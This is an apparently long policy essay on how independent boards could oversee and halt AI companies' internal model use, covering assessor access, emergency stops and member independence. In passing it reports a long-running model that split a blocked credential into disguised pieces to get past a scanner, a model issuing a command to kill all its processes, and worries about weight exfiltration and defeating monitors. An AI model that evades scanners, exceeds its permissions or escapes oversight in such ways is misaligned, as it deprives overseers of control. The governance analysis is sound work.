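Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to resident bank examiners is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a practice. An embedded assessor has no power to halt anything and can only inform an oversight board. The agreement should therefore let the assessor report directly to the board, without redactions or delays, even when the company limits what the assessor may tell the public.

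### What the August risk report left out

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to the report, AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

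METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but understated how close the company was to two and how uncertain its estimate was.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from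 Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, metrics from training runs, computing use and forecasts for a future model. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so they could not rerun Anthropic's tests on them.

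Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says they also covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continued speed-up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

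Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

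A board that had only the public report in August would have believed that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Press coverage gave the same impression. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. A board that received the private version would have known that Anthropic was close to the threshold and unsure which side it was on. A board that could also request the underlying indicator could have done METR's calculation. A board with the right to check internal data might have reached METR's wider conclusions well before November.

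This probably wouldn't have led the board to halt the July models, since METR agreed that their risk was low. But the board would have had more time to prepare for stronger ones. Twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's report and METR's review. At twice the earlier pace, that is as much progress as about five and a half months would have brought before.

The board would still have had to act under uncertainty. METR's team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the historical pace. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access to it might have narrowed the disagreement without settling it.

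The board would also need to know what each figure measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a 12-fold speedup in the staff's work doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra reasons that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms would need to improve two to three times faster to double overall progress. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor must then speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. These assumptions are rough, but a board could be badly misled if it compared the staff's estimate of 12 directly with the threshold of 2.

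### Trade secrets and security

McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. This is a reasonable concern, and not only for Anthropic's profits, since faster progress at every lab would leave less time for safety work. But it is mainly a reason not to publish the evidence. A small board with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

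The board also wouldn't need to know all of the company's secrets. To decide whether Heron may merge code, members need its test results, permissions and incident history, but rarely the details of how the company trained it. A board examining research acceleration would need some of those details, but it could limit access to one or two members or a technical expert working for the board.

Each additional reader still creates some risk. A member might leak information, take it to a competitor or lose it to hackers. Outside experts can be hacked too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but an assessor with credentials for unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

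Security clearances would reduce the risk from the readers themselves. But they take time, and whoever grants them could use them to exclude a member who is critical of the company. The company should have to give reasons for any exclusion and decide each application by a deadline, so that it cannot keep a seat empty by leaving an application pending.

Reading on site would reduce the risk of copying. Gomez and colleagues list clean rooms (controlled environments for examining sensitive material), tiered access, and limits on how long and how much an auditor may read. But members who read on site cannot easily take a puzzling log to an outside expert. The company also gains some control over the schedule, so the board should be able to enter at short notice, particularly after an incident.

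Narrow redaction is more useful for reports shared beyond the board. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Having both lets a reviewer judge whether the missing material changes the conclusion. For its 2026 assessment of research acceleration, METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. But a company can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

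"Narrow" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate competitors, but the redactions covered most of METR's best evidence. A neutral person with access to both the full and redacted versions could rule on disputes over what staff, government and the public may see. The oversight board should have the full version from the start, so that it can act on the evidence before the company and the assessor agree on what to publish.

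## How a board would restrict or halt a system

Once an oversight board has reliable information about a system, it needs ways to act on that information, including options milder than a shutdown. A board that could only allow full use or none might tolerate one badly chosen permission rather than turn off a model that dozens of researchers depend on.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that control requires someone who can notice serious trouble, contest the decision, shut the system down and undo what was decided. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The power to halt covers shutting down and undoing, and it can take at least five forms. Apollo's proposal leaves most of their terms open, but one workable set would be:

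| Form | Who may trigger it | Evidence required | How long it lasts | Who may lift or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before first use | Nobody has to; every new system waits | The company must show that the planned use is acceptably safe | Until the board votes | The board |
| Approval with conditions | The board, when it approves | A specific risk that the condition would reduce | Until the approval expires, for example after 90 days | The board |
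| Narrowing of users or tasks | The board, or the IDT (the staff team that runs the controls) | A problem with a particular group, tool or use | Until a fixed review date | The board |
| Temporary suspension | A duty officer | A credible warning that staff cannot quickly rule out | 24 hours, then as long as a panel of the board decides | The panel or the full board |
| Permanent withdrawal | The full board | An investigation finding no acceptable fix | Indefinitely | The board, on a new application |

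Requiring the board's approval before a system is first used puts the burden of proof on the company. It would also change how some companies work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside safety tests finished after broad internal deployment. Another said that only some of these tests, including those for scheming and hacking, were finished beforehand.

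A board could borrow a step from OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so a company would have to extend this step to the use of finished models.

Conditions work best when staff can measure compliance. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the share of critical code that a system may write on its own and issuing access credentials that expire. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how long their models run without human steering and what share of model-written changes a person reviews. A board could set limits on both. Meeting conditions also takes resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates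 that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a lot but much less of a burden than stopping the work.

Narrowing has to be quick because it often responds to something that has just gone wrong. The IDT should therefore be able to remove a user or a tool without asking the board, but only the board should be able to restore them. Otherwise the head of research could press the IDT to reverse its restriction.

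A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a withdrawal because it is easier to undo. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking capabilities, but it had not established that it did. By September the company had concluded that Astra did have them, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It justified moving ahead by citing safeguards it had strengthened and tested in the meantime. So lifting a suspension doesn't require showing that the original worry was mistaken.

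The board should still be careful about what counts as proof that a fix works. Before restoring internal access to a model built for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and that everything they missed was of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out, and a board might have rated it more severely. A board would also want tests on new situations, since OpenAI had used the old failures to develop its improvements.

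After a board permanently withdraws a model, the model's weights may remain on the company's servers, code it wrote may be in the main codebase, and its output may be in the training data for its successor. A withdrawal order would need to cover all of these, or staff could comply with it fully and still leave much of the danger in place.

### Silence, absence and deadlock

A board's rules must determine what happens when it fails to decide. Either use stops unless the board approves it, or use continues unless the board objects. Under Apollo's procedure, the board must approve use before the IDT opens access. But Stix and colleagues also say their recommendations are built around "tripwires", test results that oblige a company to act. It isn't entirely clear whether a system that reaches none of them would still need a vote.

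Suppose a board has six members, needs four present to vote, and has ten days to rule on Heron, the hypothetical research model. The board might ask for more data and let the deadline pass. Three members might be away, leaving too few for a vote. Or all six might attend and split three to three. In all three cases, Heron stays off under the first rule, while under the second all 400 researchers get access, even if no board member has concluded that this is safe.

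The default therefore determines which side needs a majority. With all six members present, management needs four votes to use Heron under the first rule, while its opponents need four votes to stop it under the second. Three of management's allies could prevent an objection by staying away, and three opponents could block an approval in the same way. Substitute members would make both tactics harder.

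A rule that stops use by default suits new systems and powerful new permissions, where a mistake may be hard to reverse, but it would be a poor fit for the many small changes staff make each week. Those changes could go ahead after, say, five working days unless any member asks for a vote. The board's silence would then be better evidence of consent, because a single worried member could have asked for a vote.

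OpenAI's training guidelines avoid deadlock by giving each senior reviewer a veto. 卜 reports that the reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Suppose there are three reviewers who judge independently, each with a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous run and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. Letting any one of them veto a run would stop 94% of dangerous runs, compared with 65% under majority vote. But it would also stop 27% of safe runs, compared with about 3% under majority vote.

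The benefit would be smaller in practice because the reviewers are all senior staff at the same company and may be reluctant for the same reasons. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring four groups to sign off on risky deployments and letting each of them halt work in an emergency. It also warns that a company can easily ignore such a process if it isn't committed to it.

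### Emergency stops

Even a board with good default rules may be too slow when an approved system misbehaves. Suppose one model runs for 10,000 agent-hours a day, where an agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour. About 220 researchers would generate that much at the rate The Rundown AI reported for OpenAI. If the board meets every 90 days, a problem discovered at a random time waits an average of 45 days for the next meeting.

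| Who can stop the model | Wait | Agent-hours before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The full board, at its next meeting | 45 days | 450,000 |
| An emergency panel of the board | 24 hours | 10,000 |
| A duty officer | 1 hour | About 417 |

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so most of the delay comes from people.

The board should delegate the emergency stop to a duty officer and keep its other powers. The officer could suspend a system but could not approve one, loosen a condition or make a withdrawal permanent. Within 24 hours, a panel of board members would confirm, narrow or end the suspension, and the full board would review the case within perhaps two weeks. If the panel failed to meet, the suspension should continue. Otherwise management could restart the system by making it hard for the panel to meet.

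Quick review also makes the officer more willing to act. A mistaken stop that the panel ends after 24 hours delays 10,000 agent-hours of work. If only the full board could end it, the same mistake might delay 450,000 agent-hours, so the officer would probably wait for more certainty before ordering a stop.

OpenAI already delegates the authority to stop an activity. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For Astra, this monitoring covers all use with tools, so the stop should apply to internal deployment as well as training. The word "expects" leaves the teams some discretion. The September guidelines for training are firmer, because a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges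 a priority alert in time. But someone could acknowledge the alert and let the run continue, so a board would want the run to pause unless staff resolve the alert in time.

After a serious alert, someone who isn't waiting for the result should decide whether to restart the work. In OpenAI's safeguards for long-running models, a monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after deciding that the alarm was false. That is reasonable for routine interruptions, since the user often understands the task best.

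The agent-hours in the example leave out the time before anyone notices a problem. If that takes a week, the model has already run for 70,000 agent-hours, and the totals become 520,000, 80,000 and about 70,417. The officer is now only slightly better than the panel, and the company would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster stop. Harm also may not grow steadily with use. A model might copy its weights to an outside server within minutes, so limits on its permissions would have to prevent that harm beforehand.

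### Systems that keep changing

If changes to an approved system never required a new vote, the company could win approval for a modest system and gradually turn it into a powerful one. But a board that had to vote on every change would either stop most work or approve changes without reading them.

A practical solution is for the board to approve a range within which staff may change the system freely. A new vote would be necessary if:

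- retraining moved results on a fixed set of tests beyond an agreed margin;
- the system gained a tool or permission outside its approval;
- it ran for longer without human review;
- staff wanted to use it on monitoring software or a successor's training;
- new evidence undermined the reasons for the original approval.

The margin should be measured from the last version the board approved. Suppose the board allows improvements of up to 5% without a vote, and staff make ten updates that each improve the model by 2%. If they compare each version only with the one before, no update needs a vote, yet the model ends up about 22% better.

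The list includes run length because a model can become riskier without any change to its weights or permissions. OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and a model that works for days can take many more steps than the board's tests may have included.

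The last item covers new knowledge about the system. Under the September guidelines, discovering a problem that could invalidate a run's safety argument, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected training run. If a board applied the same rule to internal use, a model might suddenly lose its approval even though it hadn't changed.

McKee proposes that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If a company produces a significantly different version of Heron every week and testing takes three weeks, the board's evidence is always at least two versions out of date. The company would then have to test faster, update less often or keep staff on an older version. If it kept an approved version available, the board could also order a return to that version in an emergency instead of a complete halt, although the older version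 might have the same flaw.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Companies and the public can disagree about a halt even when they agree about the risk. In a second illustrative example, halting a system costs $140 million in delayed products and research, while continuing to use it might cause $50 billion in harm. Halting is worthwhile when the chance of that harm from continued use is above 0.28% ($140 million divided by $50 billion).

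If most victims were outsiders who could not recover their losses, the company might bear only a tenth of the harm. It would then compare the same $140 million with $5 billion, and keep using the system until the chance of harm reached 2.8%. Between 0.28% and 2.8%, continued use benefits the company and harms everyone else on average. Even honest, well-informed managers who are careful with shareholders' money could therefore make the wrong decision for the public.

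This calculation assumes that the halt removes the risk completely, that everyone knows the chance and the costs, and that money measures the harm adequately. Relaxing these assumptions can move the threshold in either direction. If a halt prevents only half the risk, perhaps because researchers move their work to a similar model, the threshold doubles to 0.56%. If the harm is irreversible, acting well below 0.28% may be sensible. Part of the $140 million may also be business that goes to competitors, which is a much smaller loss to society than to the company.

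The example also leaves out the safety benefits of internal use, since researchers may need the model to find security flaws or study how models misbehave. If a halt also prevented $60 million worth of safety work, its total cost would be $200 million and the threshold would rise to 0.4%. The board could reduce this loss by letting safety work restart first. OpenAI did something similar when it moved research to more secure environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

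A halt might also let a less careful rival move ahead. If that raised the chance of the same harm elsewhere by 0.1 percentage points, the threshold would rise from 0.28% to 0.38%. The concern is realistic. In August 2026, when OpenAI had paused some of its work, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But any company can make this argument about any halt, and a two-week suspension rarely decides who leads, so a board should ask for evidence about the particular rival and the likely delay.

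The biggest difficulty is that nobody can measure *p* precisely. By the rule of thumb the board used for Heron, it would take about 1,070 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that even a simple failure rate was below 0.28%, and nobody can run that many realistic trials of a $50 billion disaster. The example is therefore more useful for showing which way a company's judgment is likely to lean than for deciding when a board should act.

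### Halting too often, or never

An oversight board might not choose the public's threshold for halting a system either. Members with no financial stake in the company would lose little from a halt, but the public might blame them for an accident, so they could become too cautious. Wrongful halts would delay research, and staff who lose work to repeated false alarms may start to ignore warnings or look for ways around the controls.

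Automated safeguards already risk interrupting legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly flag legitimate activity and slow, pause or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The warning concerned the customer version, but OpenAI also made the first safeguards for its internal long-running model deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

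One worry is that a board would approve everything. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans that require a company to halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under strong pressure to let progress continue. In Westover's view, companies would then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

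An oversight board that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every very capable model, but if it gave in to pressure, it would accept weak arguments. It would help to ask a narrower question, such as whether 40 people may use Heron for small experiments for the next 90 days, with a monitor and without access to its successor's code. Evidence can support a claim that this limited use is safe more easily than a claim that Heron is safe in general. This helps less with the most capable models, which might defeat the monitor that the narrower claim depends on.

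Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late. A board that controls only internal use is open to this criticism, because any model it refuses already exists and someone could steal it. Refusal would reduce the danger from use but not from theft, so the company would need to secure the weights before asking for approval.

A board's record would not easily show whether it halted systems too often. Suppose the board followed the arithmetic above and halted systems that each had exactly a 0.28% chance of causing the $50 billion harm. On average, only one halt in about 357 would prevent a disaster. The others would look like expensive mistakes, even though all 357 together would cost about as much as the harm they prevented. A sensible board might therefore produce a record of mostly unnecessary halts, which no company would tolerate for long.

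Milder restrictions are easier to justify than a full halt because they cost less. If removing one permission costs $5 million and would prevent a $50 billion harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of that harm exceeds 0.01%. A board could impose many restrictions of that size and keep full halts for cases where nothing smaller would work. Because full halts would then be rare, staff might not know whether the procedure works, so the company should rehearse it. McKee's test for a credible stop is whether someone has used or tested it.

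## Who sits on the board, who appoints them and who can remove them

Boards with the same rules for halting a system can make very different decisions depending on who votes. Members who could lose a job, a seat or the value of their shares have a personal reason to keep the system running. Much of the thinking about how to choose members comes from work on AI ethics boards, a broader category.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines such a board as a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior. It lists six things the board could do: advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's ethics principles, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. A board could do all six and still have no authority over a model that the company never releases,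 so an oversight board's charter would have to explicitly cover internal use.

| Design choice | Options that Schuett and colleagues consider | What would suit an oversight board for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | From advice to delaying or vetoing deployments | A veto that covers internal use |
| Legal structure | A team or committee inside the company, or a separate body under contract | Either, if management cannot disband it at will |
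| Size | Existing boards had between 7 and 22 members | Small enough to meet within a day |
| Appointment | The directors, a formation committee or the board itself | Someone other than management |
| Decision rule | A majority of all members or of those present, with a quorum | A rule that still works when members are absent or conflicted |
| Resources | Money, information and outside expertise | These, plus computing power for tests |

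Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, once had 22 members. It now has 20, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). A board that reviews a few internal systems would need fewer. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Sunstein suggests five for a proposed US government commission. But small boards are more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. A six-member board that needs four votes to act can do nothing if three members have to abstain because they own company shares.

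Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board gives its members at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings. That is longer than Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. Remote meetings need two days' notice, or less in an imminent emergency, which is much closer to what a board overseeing internal deployments would need.

### Employees, outsiders or a mix

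| | Employees | Outsiders | A mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Know the company's systems well | May be experts, but know these systems less well | Employees explain and outsiders question |
| Speed | Can meet the same day | Slower, especially if part-time | Depends on whether outsiders must be present |
| Access to secrets | Already have much of it | Need agreements and secure access | Management might brief only the employees |
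| Freedom from management | Weak, since management controls their jobs | Stronger, if management doesn't control their seats | Depends on who has the votes |

The best argument for putting employees on the board is that they understand the systems. A Lawfare proposal for internal courts that rule on how AI models behave would staff them with full-time employees, both because the work requires technical knowledge and because the company would use the rulings to modify the model's weights, which outsiders cannot do. The second reason has little force for an oversight board. Its members would decide whether people may use Heron, the hypothetical research model from earlier examples, but they wouldn't retrain it, and the IDT would carry out their decision.

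Employees also hear about problems informally, while outsiders depend more on what the company shares. But Schuett and colleagues warn that an internal board would find it much harder to oppose management and that its members would have less protection from retaliation. An employee on the board might therefore know why Heron is dangerous but not say so.

Outsiders have more freedom but usually less time. Schuett and colleagues found no external ethics board that required full-time work. The policing-technology company Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with contact between them as needed. A member who spends two days a year on the work could hardly judge Heron's permissions, let alone notice that they had changed. (Government officials would also be outsiders, though they have political superiors of their own.)

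A board of outsiders and employees combines the knowledge of both groups, but its independence can depend on attendance. Suppose it has four outsiders and three employees, and decides by a majority of those present. If two outsiders miss a meeting, the employees can outvote the other two. Requiring outsiders to be the majority at every vote would fix this, though it might delay urgent decisions.

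It would be simpler to let the employees attend and speak but not vote. Schuett and colleagues note that a board can have members without voting rights. Employees could then explain how Heron works without having to vote against their own managers. They could still slant the explanation, so the outsiders would also need to question people who don't work on the project.

### How to check independence

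Companies can call a board independent without meeting any particular standard. Outsiders could judge the claim better if the company published a few facts about the members and their terms:

| What to check | What would suggest independence |
|---|---|
| Who nominates | Current members or an outside panel |
| Terms | Several years long, ending at different times |
| Removal | Only for listed reasons, and not by management |
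| Pay | Fixed before the term starts, whatever the member decides |
| Shareholdings | None in the company or its rivals |
| Employment | No recent job at the company, and none for some years afterward |
| Staff and lawyers | Hired by the board and answerable to it |
| Budget | Committed in advance, with no way for management to cut it |

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers create a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors. A chief executive who chooses board members creates the same conflict. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee for the first appointments in many cases, and think a board that appoints later members itself would be more independent. Disputes over the first members can also end a board, as when Google closed its external AI advisory council a week after announcing it, after protests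 over two of its eight members.

Staggered terms slow any attempt to take over the board. Suppose a chief executive controls appointments to a six-member board and needs four allies. One round of appointments is enough if every term lasts one year, but it takes two rounds if terms last three years and two end each year. Renewable terms can weaken this protection, because a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Meta's Oversight Board allows two renewals of its three-year terms. A single longer term with no renewal would remove that incentive, but a poor member would stay longer.

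Axon paid members of its ethics board a modest $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings. Paying by the meeting gives whoever schedules the meetings some control over members' income. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which could attract better candidates but would also mean that members lose more income if they lose their seats. Fixing the pay for the whole term would reduce both problems.

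Shares can influence a member more than pay. A member with $2 million in company stock would lose $100,000 if a halt cut the share price by 5%. A member with shares in a rival might gain from the same halt, so the company should check for both kinds of holding. Future jobs are harder to guard against, because a member might be lenient with a company in the hope of working there later. Banning members from taking a job there for two years after they leave the board would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some good candidates.

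Few part-time members could do the job without staff. Tyler Whitmer makes this point in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, arguing that OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee must hire its own dedicated, independent staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit overseeing the company may lack the staff and access it needs, although much of the relevant information isn't public. The board also needs its own lawyer, because the company's lawyers will be advising management if management disputes whether the board may halt Heron.

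A guaranteed budget protects the board only if it includes computing power for tests, which management could otherwise withhold without cutting the board's cash. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a related problem for the auditing organization AVERI, which refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. The credits help with testing but still leave AVERI somewhat dependent on companies it might audit. Pooled industry funding, which AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised as an option, would at least make an auditor less dependent on any one company.

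### What members of Meta's Oversight Board recommend

Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, published a list of minimum conditions for oversight bodies at AI companies in Tech Policy Press. They want such a body to have:

- irrevocable funding;
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause;
- members from around the world;
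- published decisions that give reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want the body to control its own membership. They argue that without these protections, a company might punish unwelcome decisions by withdrawing money or penalizing members. They want global membership because AI, like social media, affects people across borders. Publishing decisions creates precedents and lets people criticize the decisions. Members should also judge the company against standards it cannot change for convenience, such as a charter it has already committed to or international human rights law.

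Yoshino and Lemos apply these ideas to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and criticize its trustees' one-year terms and its unpublished governing agreement. They also cite fellow board member Suzanne Nossel, who criticizes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of principles for the model, for having no enforcement mechanism.

Nossel returned to the subject in September with *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Just Security, 2026), which draws on experience at Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Irrevocable funding works similarly, because a company gives up the power to cut the money before it has a reason to use that power.

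Most of these conditions would suit an oversight board for internal deployment, with some changes. When Meta removes a post, the person who wrote it can see that something has happened, but nobody outside a company would know that Heron had gained access to the job scheduler. The duty to act would therefore depend heavily on information rights. Published decisions could also reveal secrets or weaknesses, so a board might publish its reasons after a delay.

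Drawing board members from around the world would help more with setting general policies than with deciding at short notice whether to suspend a system. This could also make it harder to find enough members with the right technical knowledge for a small board. An advisory group with members from several regions could help write the usage policy without having to meet in an emergency.

The two writers have direct experience of this kind of work, but they are also recommending features of their own institution. The Oversight Board has been expanding its work on AI, publishing its first evaluation of large language models in July 2026 and an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), in October. Wider adoption of its model would presumably increase its influence. The conditions may still be right, but evidence from bodies with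 a different design would be valuable.

### One board under two removal rules

A board has little independence from a chief executive who can dismiss any member at any time and choose the replacement. This would be true even of a seven-member board made up entirely of outsiders who own no shares in the company, serve staggered three-year terms, and have their own staff and budget.

Four board members vote to withdraw Heron's approval and three vote to keep it. The chief executive dismisses one of the four, appoints an ally and asks for another vote. The board then votes four to three to put Heron back in use. The members' long terms do not protect them because the chief executive can end those terms early.

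Suppose only the removal rule changes, so that members can lose their seats for serious misconduct, prolonged absence or a breach of confidentiality, but not for how they vote or for any other reason. If the next term ends in eight months, the chief executive has to wait that long to replace anyone, and Heron stays off in the meantime unless a member changes their mind.

The threat of dismissal could also change votes without anyone being dismissed. Suppose each member who favors a halt has a 40% chance of giving in if the chief executive can dismiss them, but only a 10% chance if removal requires cause. The other members always vote against the halt, and each member decides independently. The halt needs four votes, so its chance of passing would be:

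| Members who favor a halt | Dismissal at any time | Removal only for cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 66% |
| 5 | 34% | 92% |
| 6 | 54% | 98% |
| 7 | 71% | Over 99% |

If four members favor a halt, all four have to hold firm, and the chance of that is 0.6⁴, or 13%, under the first rule and 0.9⁴, or 66%, under the second. The rule therefore makes the most difference when the board is divided. The 40% and 10% are invented, and real members would influence one another. But even a board that unanimously favored a halt could fail to order one if its members feared losing their seats.

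People in power sometimes try to remove their critics. OODA Loop, a technology news site, cites Bloomberg's reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to have Helen Toner removed from the company's board of directors. Toner had co-authored a paper with some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Removal for cause requires someone to decide whether there is cause. If management decides, it could treat a member's conversation with an outside expert as a breach of confidentiality. Schuett and colleagues think removal should require both a special reason and a special majority, and that members should never be removed for their substantive decisions. Under that approach, five of the other six members might have to agree, or an arbitrator could rule.

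The rule also protects only individual members. A chief executive who cannot dismiss them might try to abolish the board, so the company should make abolition at least as hard as removal. Even an unenforceable promise might help somewhat. Sunstein makes this point about government, suggesting that a president could publicly agree to remove members of an AI commission only for cause. A company that broke a similar promise would at least have to do so openly.

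The staff who carry out the board's decisions need protection too. An article in Lawfare argues that independent safety functions have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and recommends internal governance at team level as well. In the Heron example, seven board members with secure positions might achieve little if the head of research could fire the IDT's leader for closing the accounts. The IDT's leader should therefore be removable only with the board's consent.

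### The shortage of independent experts

Strict independence tests might exclude most people who understand frontier systems. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that even the outside organizations that evaluate AI companies have close ties to them. People move between the companies, the evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work), and wealthy investors in AI companies also fund some of these charities.

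Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who worked for OpenAI, a university research center and a charity that funds AI work before co-founding the evaluation organization Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI uses both METR and Transluce as embedded assessors, so hiring several assessors may add less variety of judgment than it seems to.

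These connections don't show that anyone has changed a finding to please a company, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. The connections may also bias people in opposite directions. A former employee with shares might resist a halt, while an expert whose career depends on funders worried about AI might be too quick to support one.

But Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public has reason to trust the arrangement. In its own policy, METR asks staff to write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, and a board could apply it to every candidate and have someone outside the field answer it.

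A board could cope with the shortage by not requiring every voting member to be an expert on frontier AI. Two of seven members might know the technology in depth, while the others could come from fields such as aviation safety, cybersecurity or auditing. Judges regularly decide technical disputes by hearing experts on both sides. For Heron, the IDT could explain why it trusts the monitor, and an outside specialist could then look for flaws in the explanation. The five non-specialists might simply follow the two specialists, so the board should hear from specialists who disagree.

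The company could also manage some conflicts of interest instead of excluding everyone who has one. A former employee could sell their shares, wait a year before joining and abstain from decisions about their old team. This would make more candidates eligible, but it wouldn't remove friendships or shared assumptions. A board of mostly former employees would look compromised even if every member followed the rules.

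Companies could also share board members. Separate seven-member boards for the six companies in the September accord would need 42 people, while one shared board might need only 15. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board working with several companies could build more expertise and benefit from economies of scale. It would also depend less on any one company for funding. But its members would know several rivals' secrets, and one mistaken view about what counts as safe could affect all six companies. Separate panels with a shared technical staff might reduce both problems, though they would need more people.

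### Who holds the board to account

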